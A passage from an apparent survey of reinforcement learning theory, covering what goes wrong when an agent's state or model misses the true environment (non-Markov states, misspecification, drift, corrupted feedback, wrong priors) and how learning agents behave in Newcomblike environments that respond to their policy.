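Even fairly accurate values can lead to a bad policy. The optimal values in X are 10 for L and 9 for R, and in Y they are reversed. The learned values, 8.2 for L and 9 for R, are off by at most 1.8, yet the learned policy earns nothing after the first step. In X it chooses R, which is worth 1 less than L, and it repeats this mistake at every step, losing 10 in total. In general, an agent that acts on values with errors of up to e can lose 2e per step, or 2e/(1 − γ) in total.

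Chandak and colleagues also isolate the term that hidden information adds to each update. After Q-learning has converged in the example, playing R just after an L gives a target of 9.1, which is 0.1 too high, and playing R just after another R gives 8.1, which is 0.9 too low. The first case is nine times as common, so the errors cancel exactly and the table converges despite being wrong. They show that the term has no effect in the limit, but without further assumptions they have no good bound on the errors it causes during learning.

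### When the missing information does no harm

Some hidden information makes no difference to what the agent should do. Majeed, building on earlier work with Hutter, proved that Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent state satisfies *Q-value uniformity*, which means that each action has the same optimal value after any two histories that lead to the same state. What happens next may still depend on the history. The function F then changes from step to step, but every version has the same table as its solution, so the updates all push the estimates toward that table. Convergence also requires that the visible states keep recurring.

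The condition is also necessary, since a table with one entry per state and action cannot hold two different values for the same pair. The X/Y example violates the condition because L is worth 10 in X and 9 in Y.

In one of Majeed's examples, four hidden states appear to the agent as two, and there is only one action. Two of the hidden states look the same but behave differently. One gives a small reward and then leads to either visible state with equal probability, while the other gives no reward but always leads to the better visible state. With γ = 0.9, both have a value of 4.74, and Q-learning finds this value. In another example, the transition probabilities depend on the entire history, so no finite set of hidden states can describe them. Q-learning still found the optimal values, averaged over 50 runs.

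Majeed chose the rewards in these examples to cancel the effects of the history exactly, so they illustrate the theorem but don't show that the condition is common. The condition does hold in some ordinary cases. Suppose the lights in a warehouse follow a timetable that a robot doesn't know, and the robot's state records whether they are on. The state is not Markov, but if the lights don't affect the robot's work, the optimal values don't depend on the timetable.

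We can also group histories so that the condition nearly holds. With A actions, a suitable grouping needs at most (3/(ε(1 − γ)³))^A states to give a policy within ε of optimal, however complex the environment. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is nine million states. Majeed reduces the dependence on A from exponential to logarithmic by splitting each choice into a series of yes-or-no decisions. But constructing the grouping requires the optimal values, which the agent hasn't learned.

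### A simple agent in a complex environment

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) measures how much is lost when Q-value uniformity holds only approximately. The *distortion* Δ of an agent state is the largest difference between the optimal values of the same action after two histories that lead to the same state. Q-value uniformity means Δ = 0.

Their agent uses a modified form of Q-learning. It has no fixed exploration policy and always takes the action that currently looks best, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It also plans further ahead as it gains experience. After T steps, for large T, its regret compared with the best policy of any kind is at most about

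(√(SA) + τ) · T^(4/5) + 4Δ · T

leaving out constants and logarithms in the first term. S is the number of agent states, and the number of environment states doesn't appear at all. The *reward averaging time* τ measures how long it takes for the average reward of the best policy based on the agent state to settle down. Δ is the largest distortion over all planning horizons of at least τ steps.

The agent's average loss per step therefore eventually falls to 4Δ or less. This is close to the best possible, because in some environments every policy based on the agent state loses at least Δ per step. Dong and colleagues show that some older methods can lose about τΔ per step. If Δ is 0.02 and τ is 100, that is a loss of 2, more than the whole reward, while the new bound is 0.08. In the X/Y example, Δ is 1, so the bound is no help because it allows a loss of 4 per step.

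Dong and colleagues say that their agent can operate with some competence in any environment, but traps are an exception. For τ to be finite, the policy's average reward must approach the same value from every possible history. In the two-door example, every policy averages 1 in heaven and 0 in hell, so τ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The guarantee also takes effect extremely slowly. With two states and two actions, the first term of the bound, including its constants, stays above 0.1 per step until about 10²² steps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are very weak and rarely predict actual performance.

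They also simulated a service station where each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always takes one step. Slow service is free but finishes with probability 1/2 at each step. New customers arrive less often as the longest service time among the last twelve customers increases. The agent sees only whether a customer is present.

Always serving fast earns $0.50 per step, and always serving slowly earns about $0.09. An agent that has only ever served slowly sees customers arrive at an empty station about 10% of the time. If it assumes that this rate is fixed, it calculates that fast service would earn only $0.05. Another agent tried fast service on a small share of steps, but occasional fast service barely affects the longest of twelve service times, so this agent stuck with slow service too. Averaged over 200 simulations, Dong and colleagues' agent learned to do better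 than both. These simulations used smoother schedules than those in the theorem. With the theorem's schedules, the agent improved only after a very long time.

### How to detect a missing state

A statistical test can show that a state is not Markov. We group the records by state and action, split each group by what happened one step earlier, and check whether the outcomes differ between the parts by more than chance would explain.

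In 1,000 steps of the X/Y example, with L played 90% of the time, the agent plays R about 100 times. About 90 of these plays follow an L, and all of them earn a reward of 1. The other ten follow an R and earn 0. If the previous action made no difference, the probability that all ten zero rewards would fall on the ten plays that follow an R would be about one in 17 trillion.

Testing is harder when the relevant event is further back. With ten observations and four actions, looking back two steps splits each group into 1,600 smaller ones, most of which will contain little data. A test may also find nothing because it checks for the wrong kind of dependence, or because the exploration policy never reached the situations where the hidden state matters. Limited training can also create hidden state that the training data don't reveal, which a later section covers. With enough data, a test will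 also detect violations that do no harm, such as the warehouse lights.

Two cruder checks relate more directly to performance. The first is to follow the learned policy and compare its actual reward with the value in the table. In the example, the reward is at most 1 and the table value is 9. The second is to repeat the training with a different exploration policy, which can reverse the agent's preference in the example but would not change the values Q-learning converges to in an MDP.

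### What memory costs

An agent that remembers its last action can always tell X from Y, because it is in Y after L and in X after R. The table grows from two entries to four, and Q-learning finds the policy worth 10.

A little memory can help even if the state is still not Markov. Kara and Yüksel describe a machine that breaks down because of a disturbance the agent cannot see. The disturbance continues into the next step with probability 0.6, and repairs fail while it lasts. When the agent sees only whether the machine is working now, it learns to repair the machine as soon as it breaks, at a total discounted cost of about 1.66. When it also remembers the previous step, it learns to wait until the machine has been broken for two steps in a row, which lowers the cost to about 1.59.

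For a POMDP, Kara and Yüksel bound the loss from remembering only the last N steps. Suppose two observers start with different beliefs about the hidden state and then see the same N steps. One starts with the correct belief given the full history, and the other with the long-run frequencies under the exploration policy. Let L_t be the average distance between their final beliefs when the window starts at step t, in the worst case over policies. If costs are at most c, the expected loss is at most

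(2c/(1 − γ)) · Σ γᵗ L_t

In the X/Y example, a window of one step makes L_t zero because the last action reveals the hidden state. When observations are less informative, L_t has to be very small to keep the loss low. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, keeping the loss below 1 on a scale of 10 requires L_t, which ranges from 0 to 2, to be about 0.005.

Kara and Yüksel argue that an average over histories suits POMDPs better than the worst-case measures of Dong and colleagues and of Chandak and colleagues, because a few unlucky sequences of observations can leave two observers disagreeing widely even if they nearly always come to agree. But Kara and Yüksel's bound requires a hidden Markov state.

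Adding memory makes the table larger. With ten observations and four actions, each remembered step multiplies the number of states by 40, so three steps of memory turn ten states into 640,000. According to the regret bounds for finite MDPs, learning could then take 64,000 times as long, even if the diameter stays the same.

Chandak and colleagues instead trained a neural network to compress the history into a state that predicts the next observation. They tested it on pole balancing and hill climbing, both with velocities hidden, and on a random walk that depends on all its past positions. Their agent learned all three tasks, while a standard deep Q-network that saw only the latest observation appeared to learn nothing significant. They show only one run per task, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

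Replacing the table with a formula can also prevent convergence. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) studies the simplest case, where each value is a weighted sum of known features. Estimates of the value of one fixed policy still converge if the process is ergodic and its dependence on the past fades quickly enough. Their average error, measured against the policy's value in the auxiliary MDP, is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any weighted sum of the features could achieve.

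Q-learning with features is not guaranteed to converge, even in an ordinary MDP. Kara identifies three exceptions. In the first, the auxiliary MDP is exactly linear in the features. In the second, the exploration policy covers the features almost as thoroughly as the policy being learned, which is a severe restriction when γ is close to 1. In the third, each feature only marks membership of one group of states and actions, so the formula reduces to a table.

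These results compare the learned values with those of the auxiliary MDP. Kara gives error bounds for the real environment only when that environment is a POMDP and the agent remembers a fixed number of steps.

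## How much is lost when the environment is nearly in the class?

No engineer's model matches a real environment exactly, so strictly speaking the guarantees for realizable problems almost never apply. They are still useful when a small mismatch causes only a small loss, but in other cases a 1% error can deprive the agent of most of the attainable reward or make learning exponentially slow.

### One percent wrong at every step

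Suppose an agent's model of an MDP has the right rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but its transition probabilities are off by up to ε in total variation. This means that after any state and action, the model puts at most ε of the probability on the wrong next states. We want to know how far off the model's value for a fixed policy can be.

Values are again discounted totals between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). At worst, the misplaced probability belongs to a state worth 1/(1 − γ), and the model gives it to a state worth 0. This changes the expected value of the next state by ε/(1 − γ), or γε/(1 − γ) after discounting. An error of this size can occur at every step, and the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). The total error is therefore at most

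γε/(1 − γ)²

This result is called the *simulation lemma*. It is almost the same as Chandak and colleagues' bound for agent states, and as γ approaches 1, it weakens just as quickly. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, but 99 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the rewards matter much less. If every reward is off by 0.01, the value changes by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 out of 100 when γ = 0.99.

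The simulation lemma overstates the danger, because it counts a fresh error of ε at every step, and after 200 steps these errors add up to twice the whole probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the true and modelled distributions over states still overlap. At least a share 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so the error is at most

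1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.83 out of a maximum value of 10 when γ = 0.9, and 49.7 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. No better bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr's example reaches it. In the example, the agent is in a state where the reward is always 1, but in the model it has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state where the reward is 0 forever. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the modelled value is 50.3.

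An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice as much, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent chooses. Suppose machine A never breaks down and machine B breaks down for good with probability 2% per step, but the model puts the probability at 1% for both. The agent sees no difference between them. If it picks B, it gets 33.6 instead of 100.

A model is usually most accurate in the situations its data came from. The survey also gives a version of the lemma that measures the model's error only under the policy that collected the data and adds a term for how far the evaluated policy differs from that one. The guarantee therefore weakens as the agent moves away from its old behaviour, which it must do to improve.

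### A price in every episode

The simulation lemma takes the model as given. For an agent that is still learning, theorists add a term for misspecification to the regret bound. Li and Yang (2024), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for K episodes of H steps each, which apart from logarithms is

Regret ≤ poly(d, H) · (√K + Kζ)

Here d measures the complexity of the agent's class of value functions or models, poly(d, H) is a polynomial, and ζ measures how badly the best member of the class fits the environment. The first term is the usual loss from learning. The second is a loss added in every episode, however much data the agent has. With ζ = 0.01, the second term overtakes the first after 10,000 episodes, and from then on the bound on the average loss hardly improves.

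The polynomial factor matters too. When the class consists of weighted sums of d features, the misspecification term is dH²ζ per episode, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10, H = 10 steps per episode and ζ = 0.01, that term is 10, which is also the most reward an episode can give, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Some loss is unavoidable. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites a lower bound by Bogunovic and Krause, in which regret over T pulls includes a term of order εT when the rewards are within ε of linear. An agent with few levers can avoid this term by ignoring the features and testing each lever separately, but that takes too long when there are millions. Sublinear regret is possible if the error for each lever is at most a small fraction of the amount by which its reward falls short of the best lever's, so the errors can be large only for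 levers that are far from the best.

Li and Yang's algorithm is optimistic, like UCRL2. The true function may not be in the class, so the algorithm widens its set of plausible functions by an amount that depends on ζ, to keep the best approximation in the class within that set.

An engineer rarely knows ζ, but a search procedure can find a suitable value. It sets ζ to 1 for one episode, then 1/2 for four episodes, 1/4 for sixteen, and so on. While the chosen value is above the true one, the average reward should change little from one stage to the next. If it changes by more than a set multiple of the chosen value, the procedure returns to the previous stage's policy and keeps it permanently. The regret bound is of the same order as when ζ is known in advance.

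Some goals require the agent to know an upper limit on the error. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies an agent that must name all the nearly best levers with a stated confidence. If the agent knows that the rewards are not exactly linear but has no upper limit on the error, the features don't help it, because any lever it hasn't tested might be an exception. Li and Yang's agent doesn't need this limit because its guarantee is only that its loss will be proportional to the error, however large the error is.

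More recent work extends these bounds to agents penalized for departing from a reference policy. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves such a bound directly for bandits in which the agent sees some context before it acts. For longer tasks, the proof assumes that the agent's confidence estimates are valid.

### Accurate features that don't help

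A small error can also make learning exponentially slow. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, using a version of the hidden-path problem, in which only one sequence of choices leads to a reward. They gave the agent features from which a weighted sum can predict the value of every state, under any policy, to within a small error δ.

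*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) restates the argument for bandits, where each path is a single action. With twenty choices there are about a million paths. We describe each path by a random vector of 11,100 numbers, scaled to length 1. In so many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, and we can choose them so that the dot product of any two lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If we use the rewarded path's vector as the weights, the weighted sum is exactly 1 for that path and within 0.1 of 0 for all the others.

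The features thus predict every reward to within 0.1. They would do so whichever path held the reward, so they don't help locate it, and the agent still needs about half a million attempts on average. If the rewards were exactly linear in the features, about 11,100 well-chosen attempts would be enough to work out all the weights.

Du and colleagues show that the problem remains hard even if the agent knows where every action leads and only the reward is unknown. It is also hard with almost any random set of features.

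Their result is consistent with the regret bounds that include a misspecification term, because those bounds multiply the error by a factor that grows with the number of features. Lattimore and colleagues show that this factor is about √d for bandits with d features. With 11,100 features and an error of 0.1, the product is more than 10. The largest reward is only 1, so the bound holds but gives no useful guarantee.

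Features are very useful when the error ε is small compared with 1/√d, where d is the number of features. Suppose there are 100 features, an error of 0.01, and no noise. Lattimore and colleagues' method tests about 630 well-chosen actions, fits the weights by least squares, and finds an action within about 0.3 of the best, even if there are millions of actions. For some sets of features, getting to within just over 0.01 takes at least 118,000 tests. The error grows further in longer tasks. With a simulator that can start from any state, their method finds a policy within about ε√d/(1 − γ)² of optimal. With the same features and error, and γ = 0.9, this bound is 10, which is the full range of possible values.

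How we measure the error also matters. Du and colleagues prove a similar result for transition models, but they allow an error of δ in the probability of each next state separately. With a million possible next states, errors of 0.01 could add up to 10,000. If the total variation error is small, known algorithms can learn from a polynomial number of samples.

### Accurate where?

Misspecification does much less harm in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning. A program trained on photographs is tested on similar photographs, so its average error is about what the best available predictor would achieve. A reinforcement learning agent that learns a better policy visits different states from those where it collected its data, and it prefers actions whose values it has overestimated.

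*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how least squares can pick the worse predictor for a new policy, even with unlimited data. Suppose an agent has two predictors of value. The first is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its average squared error is 0.01. The second is exact on 96% of the training data and off by just under 0.5 on the remaining 4%, so its average squared error is slightly lower. Least squares picks the second. If the agent's new policy keeps it entirely in the region covered by that 4%, the squared error is nearly 0.25, about 25 times that of the first predictor.

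One form of regression compares two predictors only on the data where they clearly disagree. In the example, this removes most of the second predictor's advantage, which comes from being slightly better in many places. With enough data, the squared error under any new policy is at most 17 times the best predictor's squared error at its worst point, however much the policy changes the data. Its designers apply the method to environments with low coverability, meaning that one distribution can easily cover everything the policies reach. They know of no efficient way to compute it, and it requires the class to contain a predictor that is accurate everywhere.

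Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, criticize bounds with a misspecification term mainly because such bounds typically need a model that is accurate over the whole state space. Realistic approximations often fail completely outside certain regions. For example, a household robot may model furniture well but visitors poorly, and the largest error then determines the bound.

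Li and Yang partly answer this criticism by requiring only that the error be small on average over the states a policy visits. But their condition covers every policy, including ones the agent would never choose, and it limits the average of the error's fourth power as well as of the error itself. If ζ = 0.1, a region where the class is off by 1 can take up at most one step in 10,000 under any policy. The condition therefore allows large errors only in places the agent can hardly reach. Some policy would keep the robot with the visitors all day, so the bound still requires a good model of them.

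### Drift

An environment can also depart from the class by changing over time. The best policy in January may be poor in June, so a fixed benchmark makes little sense. Theorists instead use *dynamic regret*, which compares the agent in each round with the best policy for that round. They measure how much the environment changes with a *variation budget* Δ, which is the largest change in any policy's expected reward from one round to the next, summed over all T rounds. Other definitions add up changes in the MDP itself. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has separate budgets for rewards and transitions, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) has one for the equations that govern a physical system.

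The simplest defence against drift, as with UCRL2, is to restart on a schedule, every W rounds. Relearning adds about √W of regret after each restart, or T/√W in total, while drift between restarts adds at most about WΔ in total. These two amounts are equal when W = (T/Δ)^(2/3), which gives regret of order Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3). If rewards change by 1 in total over a million rounds, the agent should restart every 10,000 rounds and loses about 0.01 per round. If they change by 0.001 every round, it should restart every 100 rounds and loses about 0.1 per round for as long as the drift continues.

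Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, achieve the best possible rate without knowing how much the environment will change. If L is the number of periods between changes, their regret is of order

min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T}

for bandits and episodic MDPs. With ten periods in a million rounds, √(LT) is about 3,200, whereas the older rate of L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for scheduled restarts is about 21,500. For MDPs without episodes, they also need to know L, Δ or the largest diameter, or else accept an extra loss of order T^(3/4).

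Their method, called MASTER, runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm for periods of different lengths. Short runs detect large changes quickly, and long runs detect small ones. MASTER restarts everything when the rewards are much higher than the current estimate of the best attainable reward, or much lower than the copies predicted.

MASTER's constants are a serious problem. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that its tests for change can never trigger in tasks shorter than 1.24 billion rounds. For a bandit with two levers and the recommended settings, that minimum rises to 143 billion. The regret bound is larger than the total reward on offer until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, which would take more than 12,000 years at a thousand rounds a second. In the paper's simulations of bandits that change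 abruptly, methods based on standard statistical tests for change consistently did better than MASTER.

Not knowing the budget can also cause a loss that no algorithm avoids. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, considers levers whose rewards have no noise, so one pull reveals a lever's current reward. The agent must still check the other levers, because one of them may have improved. If it checks often, it wastes pulls when nothing changes, and if it checks rarely, it is slow to notice an improvement. Any single policy used for every budget does worse on some budget than a policy designed for that budget, by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4), where A is the number of levers. With 10,000 rounds per lever, the factor is about ten.

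Even the best rates are sublinear only if Δ grows more slowly than T. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) derives the same condition for agents that use changing websites. Gerogiannis and colleagues note that linear regret is unavoidable under steady gradual change unless the environment eventually settles down.

### Corrupted feedback

Corruption bounds cover an environment that is usually in the class but sometimes departs from it, for example because of fake reviews or fraudulent ad clicks. An adversary can alter the rewards and transitions, and C is the total change over T rounds. The benchmark is still the best policy for the uncorrupted environment.

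Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first sublinear guarantee for episodic tasks with corrupted transitions. Leaving out other factors, their regret is of order (1 + C)√T + C². Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to

√T + C

for finite MDPs, which is the best possible. With C = 1,000 and a million rounds, the older expression is about two million, more than the total reward, and the newer one is 2,000. Their algorithm does not need to know C. It runs several learners side by side, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and balances their losses against what each design allows.

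For problems with linear structure, the standard optimistic algorithms can lose as much as √(CT), or about 32,000 in the same example. Wei and colleagues recover the rate √T + C for linear MDPs, but their algorithm takes too long to run in practice.

The newest result concerns linear bandits with d features, where an adversary also chooses the true rewards in each round. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) achieve regret of order d√T + dC, which matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. This is hard because the adversary corrupts the reward after seeing the agent's choice. Algorithms for such problems usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it, to make up for how rarely they try some actions. An adversary can wait until the agent takes an action with 1% probability,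 and then a corruption of 1 shifts the estimate by 100. Di and Gu's estimates limit this effect, but their agent must know C in advance.

Misspecification can be treated as corruption in every round. If the environment differs from the class by ζ each round, the total corruption over T rounds is C = ζT. A regret bound of √T + C then becomes √T + ζT, which has the same form as the bounds for misspecification.

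Whether to treat a change as drift or as corruption depends on its pattern. Suppose the environment changes once, halfway through a million rounds, and stays changed. Treating this as drift gives L = 2 and a bound √(LT) of about 1,400, while treating it as corruption could give C = 500,000. A thousand isolated bad rounds are better treated as corruption, because they give C = 1,000 and a corruption bound of 2,000, but up to 2,001 separate periods and a drift bound of about 45,000. Neither bound is useful against an adversary with no limit on how much it can change the environment, which a later section considers.

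### When the truth is missing from the prior

Leike's guarantee for Thompson sampling requires the true environment to be in the class. The next example shows what can happen when it isn't.

An agent has two levers that each give a reward of 0 or 1. It knows that the first gives 1 with probability 0.65. The second gives 1 with probability 0.48, but the agent considers only two possibilities for this probability, 0.2 and 0.7. It should pull the first lever if the probability is 0.2 and the second if it is 0.7.

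Each reward of 1 from the second lever multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.2, and each 0 multiplies them by 0.3/0.8. On average, the logarithm of the odds changes per pull by

0.48 · ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.52 · ln(0.3/0.8) ≈ 0.09

The evidence therefore favours 0.7 by about 0.09 nats (units of natural logarithm) per pull. After 100 pulls, the odds in favour of 0.7 have typically grown by a factor of about 9,000. A Thompson sampler might avoid the second lever for a while after some unlucky pulls, but it never gives either possibility a probability of zero, so it keeps trying that lever again. It eventually settles on the second lever and loses 0.17 per step forever.

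The agent updates correctly, since 0.7 predicts the rewards better than 0.2. But it would earn more if it believed 0.2, because it would then choose the right lever. Bayesian updating favours the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and this measure doesn't depend on which action is best under the hypothesis. In this example, the agent ends up choosing the wrong lever whenever the second lever's true probability is between about 0.44 and 0.65.

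More data makes the agent more certain that the reward probability is 0.7, even though the lever gives a reward only 48% of the time. The agent can't detect the problem from the odds, because they only compare the two hypotheses with each other. It could detect the problem by testing 0.7 directly against the data. If the probability were 0.7, 100 pulls would give about 70 rewards, but the agent gets about 48, which is nearly five standard deviations too few.

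A third hypothesis of 0.5 would solve the problem, although it is not exactly true either. It predicts the rewards far better than 0.7 does, so the agent would soon favor it and switch to the first lever. With one unknown number, it is easy to add enough hypotheses that one is always close to the truth. But covering ten unknown probabilities at a spacing of 0.1 takes more than ten billion hypotheses.

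## What happens when the environment responds to the agent's policy?

The environment classes described so far leave out environments containing people or programs that know how the agent tends to behave.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so after this experiment the manufacturer makes every car careful. Once other drivers learn that these cars never take risks, they start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured how well careful driving works when other drivers don't know that the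 car is careful.

Bell and colleagues model such cases as *Newcomblike decision processes* (NDPs), which are MDPs whose transition probabilities and rewards may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and action. While the policy stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, but changing the policy can change the MDP. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy. Most of a car's surroundings, for example, react only to what the car does.

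### Newcomb's problem

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take it together with a transparent box that contains a small prize ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put a large prize in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and has otherwise left it empty. Bell and colleagues use these rewards:

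| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 |

In their version, the predictor knows the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. One-boxing is then worth 10p on average and two-boxing 5 + 10p, so the policy as a whole is worth

p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. Yet for any fixed p, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing.

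Suppose a Q-learning agent increasingly favours the action with the higher estimated value but keeps trying both. If its probability of one-boxing settles at some p, its estimates approach 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing. Two-boxing then looks better by 5, so the agent moves towards it. The policy can therefore settle only at p = 0, where the agent earns 5. Both estimates are correct for the current policy, but they don't reflect that the box would be filled more often if the agent one-boxed more often.

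The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the agent cannot randomize unpredictably and the predictor foresees its actual choice, one-boxing always earns a reward of 10 and two-boxing a reward of 5. Bell and colleagues point out that this problem is an ordinary MDP, which Q-learning solves easily. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can draw random numbers that others cannot guess, but anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities it uses.

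### Ratifiable policies

A policy is *ratifiable* if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. The term comes from decision theory, where some philosophers hold that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects look best after the agent has decided, though others dispute this.

Bell and colleagues proved that if a learning agent's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often. They assume that the probability of taking an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and that if the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy. If the limiting policy included an inferior action, the estimates would eventually rank it below a better one, and the agent would switch to the better one. Tabular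 Q-learning satisfies the second assumption if its usual requirements for exploration and learning rates hold and the environment's response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the rewards and transition probabilities. The theorem also covers neural networks if their estimates converge to the true values.

An agent that stops exploring can converge to more policies. The theorem still requires the actions it keeps taking to be equally good, but allows them to be worse than the actions it has given up. Any deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, so an agent that gives up two-boxing early could one-box forever.

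They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's response is continuous, but there may be several, some better than others. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent that uses the same policy. Each receives 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. "Always A" and "always B" are both ratifiable, since switching alone would earn nothing, so an agent can settle on B and earn half as much as it would from A. Choosing A with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, but it earns only 2/3 on average.

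### Death in Damascus

In some environments, the best policy has to be random. In *Death in Damascus*, a problem Gibbard and Harper described in 1976, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where it predicts the traveller will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0.

If the traveller stays with probability p, Death waits in Damascus with probability p. Staying is then worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing 10p, so the policy is worth 20p(1 − p). The best policy is to stay with probability 1/2, which earns 5, while always staying or always fleeing earns nothing. Staying with probability 1/2 is also the only ratifiable policy, because both actions are equally good only at p = 1/2.

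An ε-greedy agent takes the action that looks best, except for a small probability ε of exploring, so it can never follow this policy. With ε = 0.1, it stays with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and its average reward is 1.8 either way. Suppose it currently favours staying. Staying then gives an average reward of 1 and fleeing gives 9, so the agent eventually switches to fleeing, which soon starts to look worse than staying. Over a long period it may spend half its time in each city, but this doesn't help, because Death responds to the agent's current policy. As ε shrinks, the agent's average reward falls towards zero.

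A softmax agent does better because it can randomize between actions. It chooses actions by the same exponential rule as Q-learning with an entropy term, and a lower temperature makes its choices less random. Bell and colleagues tested such an agent on an asymmetric version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flee with probability 2/3, which gives an average reward of 6.67. They lowered the temperature as n^(−α), where n is the number of steps so far, and counted a run as successful if the agent's estimated value of fleeing was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. They ran 20,000 simulations for each of a range of values of α, and 510,000 for each value on a finer grid between 0.5 and 0.55. The agent reliably found the best policy when the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate bent sharply at α = 0.5, and the bend persisted in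 repeated experiments.

### Policies that never settle

Slow cooling does not always make the agent converge. Bell and colleagues constructed the *Repellor Problem*, which has three actions and only one ratifiable policy, an even mixture of all three. Close to that mixture, an action's reward rises with the probability that the agent takes it. According to their formula, a 0.01 increase in probability raises the reward by about 0.05. So if an agent near the even mixture happens to favour one action, that action's reward rises and the agent favours it still more. Bell and colleagues proved that a softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges on this problem, provided that it keeps exploring and uses the same learning rate for every action.

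Bell and colleagues suspect that the same happens in a simpler problem, *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues simulated five runs of a softmax agent and five of an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01. Neither kind settled down. When the agent mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper starts to look best. Once the agent mostly plays paper, scissors looks best, and so on. In the ε-greedy runs, each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax agents with slow cooling never converge here, and that even the share of time an ε-greedy agent spends on each move never settles, but have not proved either claim.

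Failing to converge helps the agent in this game. Wins and losses are equally likely, so the average reward is −9 times the probability of a win. The only ratifiable policy, playing each move a third of the time, earns −3 per round, the worst result possible for any policy. Always playing rock always draws and earns 0. At each stage of its cycle, the ε-greedy agent plays the same move nearly every round, so it also mostly draws and earns about −0.09 per round.

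An ε-greedy agent can also benefit from instability in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it explores on 10% of steps and values each action at its average reward so far. While it favours one-boxing, p is 0.9, so one-boxing yields 9 on average and two-boxing yields 14. Its occasional two-boxing raises the average for two-boxing until the agent switches. Then p drops to 0.1 and two-boxing yields only 6, so its average quickly falls. The average for one-boxing still comes mostly from the time when the box was usually full, so the agent switches back. If the agent mostly one-boxes early on, it ends up favouring one-boxing about 83% of the time and earns about 8.8 per step. With 1% exploration, these figures rise to 99% and 9.9. An agent that mostly two-boxes early on continues to do so and earns little more than 5 per step.

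Such behaviour doesn't contradict the theorem about ratifiable policies, because this agent's policy never converges. For such cases, Bell and colleagues have weaker results that cover problems with one state and agents whose exploration fades away. If the share of time spent on each action converges, all the actions that keep a positive share must have the same value, where an action's value is measured when the agent always plays it. In Newcomb's problem these values are 10 and 5, so one action's share must approach 100%. The results allow that action to be one-boxing.

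### Players who respond, and environments that respond

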